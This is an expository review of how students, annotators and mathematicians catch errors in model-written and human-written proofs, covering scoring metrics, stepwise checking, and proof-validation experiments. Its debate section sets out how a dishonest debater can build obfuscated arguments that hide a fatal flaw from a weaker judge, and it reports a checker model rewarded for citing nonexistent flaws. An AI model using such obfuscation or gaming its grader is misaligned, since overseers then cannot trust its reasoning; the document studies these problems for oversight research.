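# How well people at different skill levels find errors in model-written mathematics

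## What it means to check a model's solution, and how success is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write worked solutions to mathematical problems, from school exercises to research-level proofs. A solution usually comes as a series of steps in ordinary mathematical prose, and it tends to read fluently whether or not it is right. The person who has to accept or reject it may be a student using the model as a tutor, a paid annotator whose verdicts help train the next model, or a mathematician deciding whether to rely on a lemma. Studies that bear on how often such readers catch mistakes, and on whether judging one step at a time helps them, differ considerably in what readers have to do and how success is measured.

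### A flawed solution in five steps

Take this problem: find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It appears, with a model's attempt at it, in a collection of 3,400 solutions whose earliest errors human experts marked, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *ProcessBench*. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024 and much weaker than today's, argued as follows:

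1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
5. Hence n = 28.

The third step is wrong. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, as the model wrote, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ). The model's formula has the wrong sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. Applying the symmetry correctly turns cos 208° into cos 152°, so the answer is 152.

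A whole-solution judgment of this attempt is "wrong". A reader can reach it without studying the argument, by checking on a calculator that cos 28° is positive and cos 208° is negative. A stepwise judgment is that steps 1 and 2 are right and step 3 is wrong, which makes the whole solution wrong. Localization means identifying step 3 as the place where the argument fails.

Steps 4 and 5 are hard to mark. Step 4 is a true statement about cosine, but it is part of an approach that doesn't lead to a solution. Step 5 is false, though it follows from the steps before it. Zheng and colleagues avoid this difficulty by recording only the first error. For *Hard2Verify*, a set of 200 solutions to olympiad-style problems, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark every step and count anything derived from an earlier mistake as incorrect. Under that rule step 5 is clearly wrong, but two careful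 readers could still disagree about step 4.

A reader can also reject the solution for a bad reason. Someone who objects to step 2 because they misremember the period of cosine reaches the correct verdict without finding the real error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, criticize research on overseeing AI for mostly scoring the verdict and paying much less attention to whether the judge identified the real flaw. The same problem arises in training automatic checkers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model rewarded for matching experts' scores could earn full reward for grading a flawed proof while citing flaws that did not exist, so they trained a second model to check the objections.

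Scores can differ widely between judging a whole solution and finding its first error. When Pandit and colleagues used the model GPT-5 as a checker, it scored 89.7% on the first task and 70.6% on the second (both are balanced accuracies, a measure explained below). Success rates for the two tasks shouldn't be ranked together when comparing studies of people, either.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

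A reader can tell from its answer that the cosine solution is flawed, but many flawed solutions reach the correct answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways this happens. Its simplest illustration is reducing 16/64 by cancelling the two 6s, which gives the correct value of 1/4. In another example, a model computes x = −5 where it should have x = 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. The paper also describes solutions that go through confused algebra and then simply state the correct result.

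How often a solution with a correct final answer contains a flawed step depends heavily on the problem. Zheng and colleagues' annotators found a flawed step in 3.5% of such solutions to grade-school word problems, 18.8% of those to a standard set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to two olympiad-level sets. Open models from 2024 wrote all of these solutions, so the percentages are out of date, but the increase with difficulty has probably held up better. The rate also depends on the model. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants judge the arguments behind correct answers to recent competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the judges required a valid proof, while OpenAI's o3, which had found about as many right answers, lost almost 30%.

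For more recent models, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited to frontier models as correct, in mathematics, physics and chemistry, came from illegitimate shortcuts. An automatic judge produced these rates, which are, if anything, low by the study's own definition, since the judge caught only 61% of the shortcuts that doctoral-level experts had confirmed. But the definition also covers some sound reasoning. One of the study's showcase examples concerns six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took a sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. The method is mathematically valid, though, because factorization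 into primes is unique and a matching product therefore settles the question. Since the reported rates mix invalid arguments with valid ones of an unwanted kind, they can't serve as an error rate against which to measure readers.

Sometimes people need only the answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early study of the subject, separates final-answer error from trace error, which is error in the written reasoning. It treats final-answer error as a fairly complete measure wherever people can check answers quickly and reliably. In a proof, the statement to be proved is known in advance, so there is no final answer to compare with a key and people have to check the reasoning itself.

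Proofs also fail in ways that calculations seldom do. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs graders to reject a proof for missing cases, a theorem applied without checking its hypotheses, an unjustified bound, or proving something other than what the problem asked. Several of these are omissions, which the reader has to notice even though no written line is false.

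How large an omission must be before it counts as an error is partly convention. Shao and colleagues use three grades, with half marks for a proof whose logic is sound overall but which has minor errors or leaves out details. Dekoninck and colleagues allow only "correct" and "incorrect", and wrote guidelines on which omissions a correct proof may contain. Pandit and colleagues give a step no credit if it leans on a claim that the solution has not adequately justified. One slightly sketchy proof could earn half marks from the first team, a pass from the second and a fail from the third, without any reader having overlooked anything. (A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer checks every step, leaves no room for this kind of discretion.)

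### Who counts as an expert

The research covers three broad groups of readers. Non-specialists, who include most of the undergraduates in experiments, have no advanced mathematical training. Trained labelers are paid annotators who passed a screening test and follow written instructions. Experts have graduate training in mathematics or comparable competition experience.

Studies define skill levels differently. For *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 undergraduates who had all passed a placement test in mathematics and English reading, so they were non-specialists who had passed the sort of screening that labelers face. Zheng and colleagues hired people with doctoral-level expertise and then required them to pass an examination and a tutorial, which puts them in two groups. Dekoninck and colleagues chose their 13 judges by contest record, and all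 of them had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. Pandit and colleagues refer to "PhD-level math experts" in their introduction and later to a group in which a "super-majority" had an advanced graduate education. Other experiments define skill by the course a student is taking.

The word "expert" may describe quite different people in two papers, and skill also depends on the problem. Zheng and colleagues report that doctoral-level annotators hesitated over olympiad problems whenever they were unsure of the right approach, and the project gave them reference solutions, which are known to be correct, to compare against. Checking is easier with a reference solution, so a study that measures the effect of skill has to give readers of different levels the same model-written solutions and the same aids.

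### Detection, false alarms and balance

Two rates describe a reader's verdicts. The detection rate is the share of flawed solutions that the reader marks as flawed. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound solutions that the reader marks as flawed. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, depends on both rates and on the proportion of flawed solutions the experimenters included.

Suppose a reader is given a hypothetical set of 100 solutions, 90 sound and 10 flawed. As Zhu and colleagues point out, accepting every solution unread gives 90% accuracy. A careful reader who catches 8 of the 10 flawed solutions but wrongly rejects 18 of the 90 sound ones is only 80% accurate, and so looks worse.

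| Reader | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 10% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Reads with care | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Balanced accuracy repairs the ranking. It first turns the false-alarm rate into its complement, the share of sound solutions that the reader correctly accepts, and then averages that with the detection rate:

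balanced accuracy = (detection rate + (1 − false-alarm rate)) / 2

Accepting every solution and rejecting every solution both score 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The share of correct verdicts can also mislead when most solutions are flawed. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a pool of 450 flawed and 50 sound explanations. If the items participants saw followed those proportions, someone who called everything wrong would have given the right verdict nine times in ten. But participants also had to name the faulty step, which they could not do simply by rejecting everything.

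Balanced accuracy also hides differences between readers. A reader with 95% detection and 35% false alarms scores 80%, the same as the careful reader in the table. A mathematician about to build on a lemma would much prefer the first reader, but a teacher marking a hundred scripts might not. Studies therefore need to report both rates. Some studies replace the ordinary average with the harmonic mean, usually called F1, which falls to zero if either component does and so gives lower scores to readers who do well on only one.

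Zhu and colleagues also correct for the possibility that a reader already knows the answer and doesn't rely on the written reasoning. They split solutions into four groups, by whether the answer is right and by whether a reader shown only the question and answer would have judged it correctly, and then average accuracy over the groups. The result measures how much the reasoning helps a reader judge, so it depends on the text as much as on the reader.

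Measured success also depends on whether steps or whole solutions are counted. In the data of Pandit and colleagues, more than half the steps written by Claude Sonnet 4 were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. The same reader's detection rates per step and per solution can therefore differ greatly, even on the same page. Chance performance also changes when the reader must locate an error instead of just saying whether there is one. A random guess at the faulty step in a five-step solution is right one time in five, not one time in two.

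### Agreement, and why it is a different thing

Detection rates require somebody to know which solutions are flawed. Often nobody does for certain, and researchers report agreement instead, meaning how often two readers give the same verdict. Some agreement comes free. Kappa is the usual correction for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a medical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. Two people labelling at random with those habits would both say "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 of the time and both say "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 of the time, which adds up to 0.52.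 Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. (Other versions of kappa define chance differently; this is Cohen's, the commonest.)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare. If two readers each reject 10 of 100 solutions but only 2 of those rejections overlap, they agree on 84 solutions. Because both accept most solutions, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.11.

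Readers can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because two people with the same training can miss the same gap. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about a tenth of their proofs, found 90.4% agreement, and inferred that each judge errs about 5% of the time. Judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the estimate comes from solving 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², where p is one judge's error rate. This equation holds only if the judges' mistakes are independent. A subtle flaw that fools one olympiad veteran is rather likely to fool another, and each shared miss raises both the agreement and the true error rate, so the 5% is better read as an optimistic estimate.

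### Injected and natural errors

Researchers can plant errors in a solution so that they know in advance where it goes wrong. For the mathematical part of *FindTheFlaws*, the researchers took problems with expert-written solutions, split each solution into numbered steps, and had GPT-4 introduce errors and state where they were. They reviewed every case by hand and kept 95, four of which still reached the right answer. Zhou and colleagues also used injected errors, 50 from each of nine categories such as wrong operators, missing steps and faulty unit conversions, so they can compare how easy different kinds of error are to spot.

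A natural error is one that the model made itself, and its location is only as certain as the judgment of the expert who found it. Natural errors are more realistic, however, and Pandit and colleagues refused to inject any errors because planted mistakes may not resemble those that models really make. It is not known how much planted errors distort detection rates, or in which direction. A crude slip in an otherwise clean solution may be easier to spot than a mistake the model made itself. But for a science dataset in the same collection, Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to plant errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search the internet, which is a harder test than many natural mistakes would set. A detection rate measured on injected errors therefore shows how well readers find errors planted in a particular way, and applying it to a model's own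 mistakes requires separate evidence.

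## Why checking step by step might help a weaker reader, and when it should not

The case for checking step by step is that a reader who can judge each step can judge the whole solution, even one they could never have written. This follows from a definition in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of training models on mathematics. The definition gives each step the value 1 if it contains no error and 0 otherwise, then multiplies the values. A single faulty step makes the product zero, so a solution is sound exactly when every step is.

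A single step is also easier to check than a whole solution. Checking the second step of the cosine solution above takes one subtraction and the knowledge that cosine repeats every 360°. A long argument in continuous prose requires the reader to remember more. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in a note on the paper *How to Write a Proof*, recalls becoming "lost in a maze of details" and losing track of what had and had not been proved. Lemmas help, because a reader can check a use of a lemma without knowing its proof. In a 1981 passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes, Van Gasteren and Dijkstra called the lemma's statement a "logical firewall" between its proof and its use.

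Someone checking a whole solution also has to decide where to look. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI checker, gpt-oss-120b, on research-level problems, both with and without that search. When the checker judged whole solutions, its scores ranked a sound solution above a flawed one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. When it judged one proposed error at a time, its scores separated fatal errors from minor or imaginary ones 90% of the time. This suggests that searching is a large part of the difficulty, although the percentages come from different sets of items, and someone checking step by step is given a place to look but not a specific error to suspect.

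### How mistakes add up

Suppose a reader checks a solution with n steps, catches each flawed step with probability d, wrongly objects to each sound step with probability f, and rejects the solution after any objection. Suppose also that the verdicts on different steps are independent.

A solution with one flawed step gets through only if the reader misses that step, with probability 1 − d, and accepts the n − 1 others, with probability (1 − f)^(n−1). A sound solution gets through only if the reader accepts all n steps. So:

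detection rate = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − f)^(n−1)

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A fairly good reader might catch a flawed step 80% of the time (d = 0.8) and wrongly object to a sound step 2% of the time (f = 0.02). On nine-step solutions, this reader's detection rate is about 83% and the false-alarm rate about 17%. On 30-step solutions, detection rises to 89%, but false alarms reach 45%, and balanced accuracy falls from 83% to 72%. The reader is no better at finding the actual flaw, which they still catch 80% of the time. The other 9 points of detection come from flawed solutions that the reader rejects only because of a mistaken objection to a sound step.

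Breaking a solution into easier pieces helps only up to a point, because each added step is another chance for a false alarm. If somebody rewrites nine steps as 30, the reader's false-alarm rate per step has to drop from 2% to about 0.6% just to keep the chance of at least one false alarm at 17%.

*Epistemic Phase Transitions* (2020) traces the worry about long chains of reasoning to David Hume, and calculates that with one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to have failed. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) asks how mathematicians can assess proofs reliably despite this fragility. Part of the answer must be that they don't reject a proof over every doubt. A mathematician who objects to a lemma may try it on an example, see that a small correction repairs it, and read on. The formulas don't account for this. They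 also assume that a reader's mistakes are spread more evenly than they are. Someone who has misunderstood a definition may object to five steps in one solution and none in the next, so the share of sound solutions rejected is lower than the formulas predict.

The research organization Ought (2020) tested the reject-on-any-objection rule with people, using film reviews instead of mathematics. Experts read a full review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and built a small tree of supporting points and quotations. Other participants each rated one step without seeing the rest of the tree. Although the trees averaged only about four steps, one scoring rule rejected 12 of 24 true claims and accepted 9 of 25 false ones. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to 8 of the 12 wrong rejections. A different rule, which the researchers chose after seeing the data,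 accepted only 1 false claim but rejected 14 true ones.

### Adding more readers

If three people vote on each step, and each gives a particular verdict with probability p, independently of the others, the majority gives that verdict with probability 3p² − 2p³. This raises d from 0.8 to 0.896 and lowers f from 0.02 to about 0.0012.

| Steps | Readers per step | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
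|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 9 | 3 | 90% | 1% |
| 30 | 1 | 89% | 45% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% | 3% |

The main benefit of voting is fewer false alarms, since two readers seldom make the same rare mistake by chance. Voting improves detection only when each reader catches the flaw more than half the time. A weak reader might plausibly catch a subtle error 40% of the time, and a majority of three such readers would catch it only 35% of the time.

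The improvement disappears when readers all make the same mistakes. Suppose nobody in the group recognizes one flaw in five, and everybody catches the other four. Each reader's d is still 0.8, and the majority's is no higher. Likewise, if 2% of sound steps look wrong to everyone, perhaps because they use an unfamiliar notation, a majority of three readers will reject 45% of sound 30-step solutions, the same share as a single reader.

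Repeated votes by one AI model come close to this situation. When Nie and colleagues polled gpt-oss-120b many times on solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the share of flawed solutions caught at a given false-alarm limit rose with the number of votes and then levelled off. With false alarms limited to 5%, voting caught 38% of flawed solutions. The same model caught 70% when one component searched the whole text and then successively smaller parts for errors, and another checked each suspected error. Three people with different training should share fewer blind spots than copies of a model, but how many fewer would have to be measured.

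### Local and global flaws

A local flaw is one that a reader can find by examining a single step and the statements it relies on. The wrong symmetry formula in the cosine solution is local. A global flaw lies in how the steps fit together, or in how the solution fits the problem. Consider this attempt to find every real x with |x − 1| + |x − 3| = 2:

1. If x < 1, the left side is (1 − x) + (3 − x) = 4 − 2x. This equals 2 only at x = 1, which is not below 1, so there is no solution here.
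2. If x > 3, the left side is (x − 1) + (x − 3) = 2x − 4. This equals 2 only at x = 3, which is not above 3, so there is no solution here.
3. Hence the equation has no solutions.

All the calculations are right, but the solution skips the numbers from 1 to 3, which all satisfy the equation. Someone who sees only step 1 or step 2 should approve it. Step 3 fails, but a reader has to ask what the two cases leave out to notice. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to count an uncovered case as an error, which gives them a step to mark but doesn't make the omission easier to see. In 8 of the 9 false claims that got past Ought's judges, the judges had also overlooked that key evidence was missing.

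A symbol can also change its meaning between steps. Here is a "proof" that the sum of any two even numbers is divisible by 4. Since m is even, m = 2k for some integer k. Since n is even, n = 2k for some integer k. Adding the equations gives m + n = 4k. Each of the first two statements is true by itself, and the addition is correct as algebra, but k can stand for a different number in each equation. If m = 2 and n = 4, k is 1 in the first equation and 2 in the second, and the sum is 6, which is not divisible by 4.

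A solution to a misread problem may be correct at every step. If the problem asks how many numbers below 100 are divisible by 6 or 9, and the solution counts those divisible by both, a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the solution with the question. Circular arguments can be even harder to catch, because the circularity may depend on something the solution leaves out. For example, a solution might use L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces both functions with their derivatives, to show that sin x / x tends to 1 as x tends to 0. The derivative of sin x is cos x, but the usual proof of that fact relies on this same limit.

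Sections of a research proof can each look plausible but fail together, for example when a definition changes from one section to another. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI models write sections of a long proof separately and review each one. Lin and colleagues added a check of the assembled proof to catch such failures.

The definition in *Right Is Not Enough* allows for global flaws, since it requires checking each step against the problem and everything before it. But a reader who has to keep all of that in mind loses much of the memory saving that made checking step by step attractive.

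Readers may also be unable to find a local flaw because the step depends on a theorem they don't know. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an AI checker on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. When the checker read each proof as a whole, it rejected 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed presented false mathematics in a rigorous-looking form, in an area the model did not know. Sun then made the checker expand every step and support each outside theorem with a proof or a precise citation. This time it rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of those 3 relied on a certain kind of group being linear, which specialists take for granted but the checker did not assume. The sample is tiny, and requiring citations may have mattered as much as checking step by step. A person who looked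 up the theorem would still have to judge whether its conditions held.

### Structured proofs

Long before language models, some mathematicians and computer scientists wanted authors to write proofs that readers could check step by step. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) recommends numbering every statement and giving each one a short proof that names the facts it uses. He breaks difficult steps into numbered sub-steps, so readers can read as much detail as they need.

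Lamport's example is a four-sentence proof, from Michael Spivak's calculus textbook, that a function whose derivative is positive throughout an interval is increasing there. Spivak takes two points a < b in the interval. The mean value theorem provides a point between them where the derivative equals (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). This ratio is therefore positive, so f(b) > f(a). Rewriting the proof as numbered steps exposes several omissions. The opening choice of two points is unjustified, since an interval may contain only one. Spivak doesn't explain why f(b) > f(a) establishes the result. The mean value theorem also requires f to be continuous, which follows from a theorem 36 pages earlier that he doesn't mention. The result is true, and a mathematician fills these gaps without noticing, but a first-year student may not be able to.

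Lamport's rules turn some global flaws into local ones. Every proof must end with a step, marked Q.E.D., that derives the original goal, so an author who has proved something else cannot validly finish. In a proof by cases, that step must also show that the cases are exhaustive. In the equation solution above, it would have had to assert that every real number is below 1 or above 3, and even a weak reader could reject that. Another rule restricts which earlier steps an author may cite, because some hold only under a temporary assumption. This rule also prevents circular reasoning within the proof, but not circular reasoning that passes through an outside theorem, as in the sine example.

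Leron (1983), in *Structuring mathematical proofs*, had already proposed a top-down format for teaching, with the main ideas first and the details later. Leron wanted to help readers understand proofs more than catch errors, and Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) later tested comprehension.

Lamport's evidence that structured proofs help catch errors is personal experience. He found a mistake in a well-known topology textbook's proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, a basic result about the sizes of sets, by writing a structured version of the proof. Another mathematician tried the same exercise and missed the mistake at first, then found it after hours of work while typing up the proof to send to Lamport. Lamport concludes that structure makes eliminating errors "possible, not inevitable". Both found the mistake while rewriting the proof, which is more demanding than reading one. Numbering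 the five steps of the cosine solution also does not make it a structured proof, because the steps have no named justifications and no rules about what each may cite.

### When nobody can find the error

Even a reader who knows that a long argument is wrong can fail to find the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in tests of debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters defend opposite answers before a less expert judge, and each round narrows the dispute to one sub-claim, until the judge can settle it. In tests with human debaters and physics questions, a dishonest debater could often produce an argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. In these "obfuscated" arguments, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but only a few of the many steps are wrong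 and neither debater knows which.

They give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false: the implication if A is true, and A otherwise. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new statement each time. That gives four claims, one of them false, and ten rounds give 1,024. An honest opponent is certain that one is false but can assign each only about a 0.1% chance of being false. Checking 100 at random finds the false one about one time in ten.

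A long argument with a flaw looks almost the same to the judge as a long, correct one, because nearly every spot check succeeds in both. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only when many steps do. They also mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years, so the difficulty can arise even when nobody intends to deceive.

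A nine-step school solution is short enough to read in full, so obfuscation is not an obstacle. It becomes an obstacle when a weaker reader needs the steps spelled out, because an expert may rely on a concept that replaces pages of elementary reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version a human can judge may be infeasibly long even when the version an AI can judge is short. The final sub-claims must also be very easy to judge. In some of the physics arguments, the judge had to be at least 99% confident in these sub-claims to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

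Later replies are theoretical results about idealized debaters and don't measure how well people read. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) leaves open whether an honest debater can always have an efficient strategy when the full human-checkable argument is too long to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the task so that the critic doesn't need to know where the flaw is. One debater splits the claim into sub-claims, the other, the critic, gives each a probability, and the first must then say which probability is wrong and in which direction. Under these rules, an honest critic can defeat any incorrect argument. A correct argument is guaranteed to win only if it is stable, which means roughly that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A long, correct proof that one small slip would ruin therefore has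 no such guarantee.

### Predictions for experiments

If this account is right, experiments with real readers should find the following:

- Stepwise judgment improves detection of local flaws most among readers who have the knowledge to check each step but lose track of long arguments. It does little for those who don't know the theorem a step uses.
- False alarms increase with the number of steps, and faster for readers who often object to sound ones.
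- Localization improves less than detection, because some rejections of flawed solutions rest on objections to sound steps.
- Readers who see steps in isolation miss more omitted cases, changed meanings and misread problems than readers who also see the problem and the whole solution.
- Majority votes reduce false alarms more than they improve detection, and they help less when the readers share the same training.

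## Experiments on students and mathematicians reading human-written proofs

Researchers in mathematics education have directly compared how beginners and mathematicians judge human-written proofs. The task, which they call proof validation, is to read an argument and decide whether it proves its theorem. Three of their experiments used the same four short arguments, so their results can be compared.

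### Four arguments about multiples of 3

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) took four attempted proofs of one theorem from students' take-home tests. The theorem was that, for any positive integer n, if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n.

- Argument (a) treats odd and even squares separately, although parity has nothing to do with multiples of 3. It writes an odd number as 3n + 1, uses n for two different numbers in one equation, and ends by claiming that n is a multiple of 3 because n² = 3n(3n).
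- Argument (b) is sound. If n is not a multiple of 3, it equals 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and squaring either one gives a number that is one more than a multiple of 3.
- Argument (c) writes n² = 3x as n·n = 3x and concludes at once that 3 divides n.
- Argument (d) starts from n² being a multiple of 3 and states in its next line that n = 3m, which is what it had to prove. The algebra after that could at best establish the converse, that n² is a multiple of 3 whenever n is.

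The readers were all eight undergraduates in a proof-writing class at an American state university. Each first tried to prove the theorem, and two succeeded. They then read the four arguments one after another while thinking aloud, and went through all four again. Selden and Selden recorded a verdict at the start and end of each reading, and let students say "unsure" until the last one. The share of correct verdicts rose from 46% to 56%, 72% and finally 81%.

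Much of that rise came from students reaching a verdict where they had first been unsure. Of the 32 verdicts, the number correct rose from 15 to 26, while the number wrong fell only from 8 to 6 and the number "unsure" fell from 9 to 0. Students were right in 15 of the 23 cases where they gave a definite verdict at the start, although Selden and Selden call the first verdicts no better than chance. On the three flawed arguments alone, the detection rate rose from 42% (10 of 24) to 75% (18 of 24). No student rejected the sound argument at either point.

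It is hard to say what caused the improvement. The interviewer was the students' own instructor, who asked questions, explained conventions and helped repair small slips. By the second reading the students had also seen all four arguments, and at the end they had to choose. No comparison group reread the arguments without an interviewer.

The transcripts give some idea of how the questions affected students' judgments. One student, KC, read (d) aloud and thought it was a proof. After several questions about her reasoning, she thought silently for 30 seconds and said it wasn't one. She traced the error to the line n = 3m only later, when the interviewer asked where m had come from. The interviewer's help could also mislead students. Another student, JB, reasonably objected to the equation n² = 9n² in argument (a). The interviewer suggested that the author might have meant 9m², and JB, who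 spent 15 minutes on the argument, eventually accepted it "after variable renaming".

The students said they read proofs step by step, and most tried to. They mainly found faulty notation and algebra. Only the two who had proved the theorem themselves noticed that (d) argued for the converse. Several students relied on whether an argument felt understandable. One who accepted (d) in her final verdict said it was the easiest of the four for her to understand.

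Mathematicians did much better on the arguments with clear mistakes. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave the four arguments to eight research-active mathematicians, who also thought aloud. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave them to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in England. These participants read alone, on a screen, and had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The table shows how many readers in each group rejected each argument.

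| Argument | Interviewed students, first verdict (of 8) | Interviewed students, final verdict (of 8) | Students reading alone (of 18) | Interviewed mathematicians (of 8) | Mathematicians reading alone (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) many errors | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| (b) sound | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| (c) missing reason | 4 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| (d) assumes the conclusion | 2 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

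All 20 mathematicians rejected (a) and (d). Inglis and Alcock included a third argument with a clear mistake, about prime numbers, and all 12 of their mathematicians rejected it. The undergraduates rejected these three arguments 48% of the time (26 of 54). They also rejected the sound argument (b) 39% of the time, so they barely distinguished good arguments from bad ones. The two groups' total reading times did not differ significantly, so the undergraduates were not simply hurrying.

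On the three flawed arguments in the table, students who read alone had a detection rate of 56%, compared with 75% for interviewed students at the end of their interviews. The difference fits the idea that an interviewer's questions help. But the two groups came from different countries and courses, and thinking aloud may have helped the interviewed students even without the questions, because it pushes readers to explain the text to themselves.

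### How mathematicians check a line

Weber's mathematicians checked some steps more carefully than others. He counted 225 times that one of them read an assertion that could be right or wrong. They accepted 122 of these assertions immediately and without comment, rejected 20, and could not decide about 6. They doubted the other 77 at first and then accepted them, nearly all in a second set of harder arguments from number theory.

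The mathematician constructed something close to a proof of the doubtful assertion in only 15 of those 77 cases. In 33 they gave an informal reason, and in 19 they relied on examples. They noticed a pattern, saw that the reason one case worked would generalize, or looked for a counterexample and found none. Twice a single example was enough. One mathematician met the true claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even, worked out that 3² + 1 = 10, and read on. The other 10 explanations did not fit any category.

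This selective checking caught all the clear mistakes. All eight mathematicians rejected (a), (d) and the flawed argument about primes, which Weber wrote for his study and Inglis and Alcock later borrowed. Only four accepted a sound, published proof about odd perfect numbers. The other four got stuck on one of its assertions. Three of them gave no verdict, and one thought the proof was probably valid. Five of the eight ran out of time for the last two arguments.

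None of the eight worked in number theory, and some said they read differently outside their own field. An analyst trusted his intuition in analysis but had to check every step logically elsewhere. A combinatorialist, by contrast, said he would probably just believe a printed proof in an unfamiliar field. A doctorate in mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader will check a given proof closely, and experiments on expert readers should record their specialties as well as their degrees.

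### The link between one line and the next

A reader can agree with every line of an argument and still have no good reason to accept its conclusion. Argument (c) correctly states that 3 divides n if n·n = 3x, but the same wording with 4 in place of 3 would lead to the false conclusion that n is a multiple of 4 whenever n² is (n = 2 is a counterexample). Argument (c) omits the reason the step works for 3, which is that 3 is prime and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Researchers call a principle like this, which justifies the move from earlier lines to a new one, a warrant.

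In a 2005 study that Weber summarizes, he and Lara Alcock asked 13 undergraduate mathematics majors to assess a flawed proof in real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them for a legitimate mathematical reason. Counting verdicts alone would have given a detection rate of 46%, although only 15% of the students found a real fault. Most of the students didn't work out what principle each line relied on or check whether it held.

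Inglis and Alcock looked for the same weakness by recording readers' eye movements with cameras in the screen. The undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about as long on the formulae over six proofs, 370 seconds for the undergraduates and 349 for the mathematicians, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words. Words such as "since" and "therefore" carry most of the logical structure of a proof. The mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the undergraduates, and most of the extra movements were between neighboring lines.

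To see whether these movements were searches for warrants, Inglis and Alcock examined the argument about primes. They classified six of its links between neighboring lines as needing a warrant and two as not needing one. Then they counted how often a reader went from a line back to the previous one and returned. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times on the links that needed a warrant than on those that didn't, and the students did it 5.0 more times. The difference between the groups was just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

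This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The counts appear to be totals over six links of one kind and two of the other, so readers who looked back more often everywhere would also show a larger difference. We also can't tell from eye movements why a reader looked back. The faulty line in this argument falsely claims that every number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. Readers could find this error by trying 9, whose only prime factor is 3, but not by rereading the previous line.

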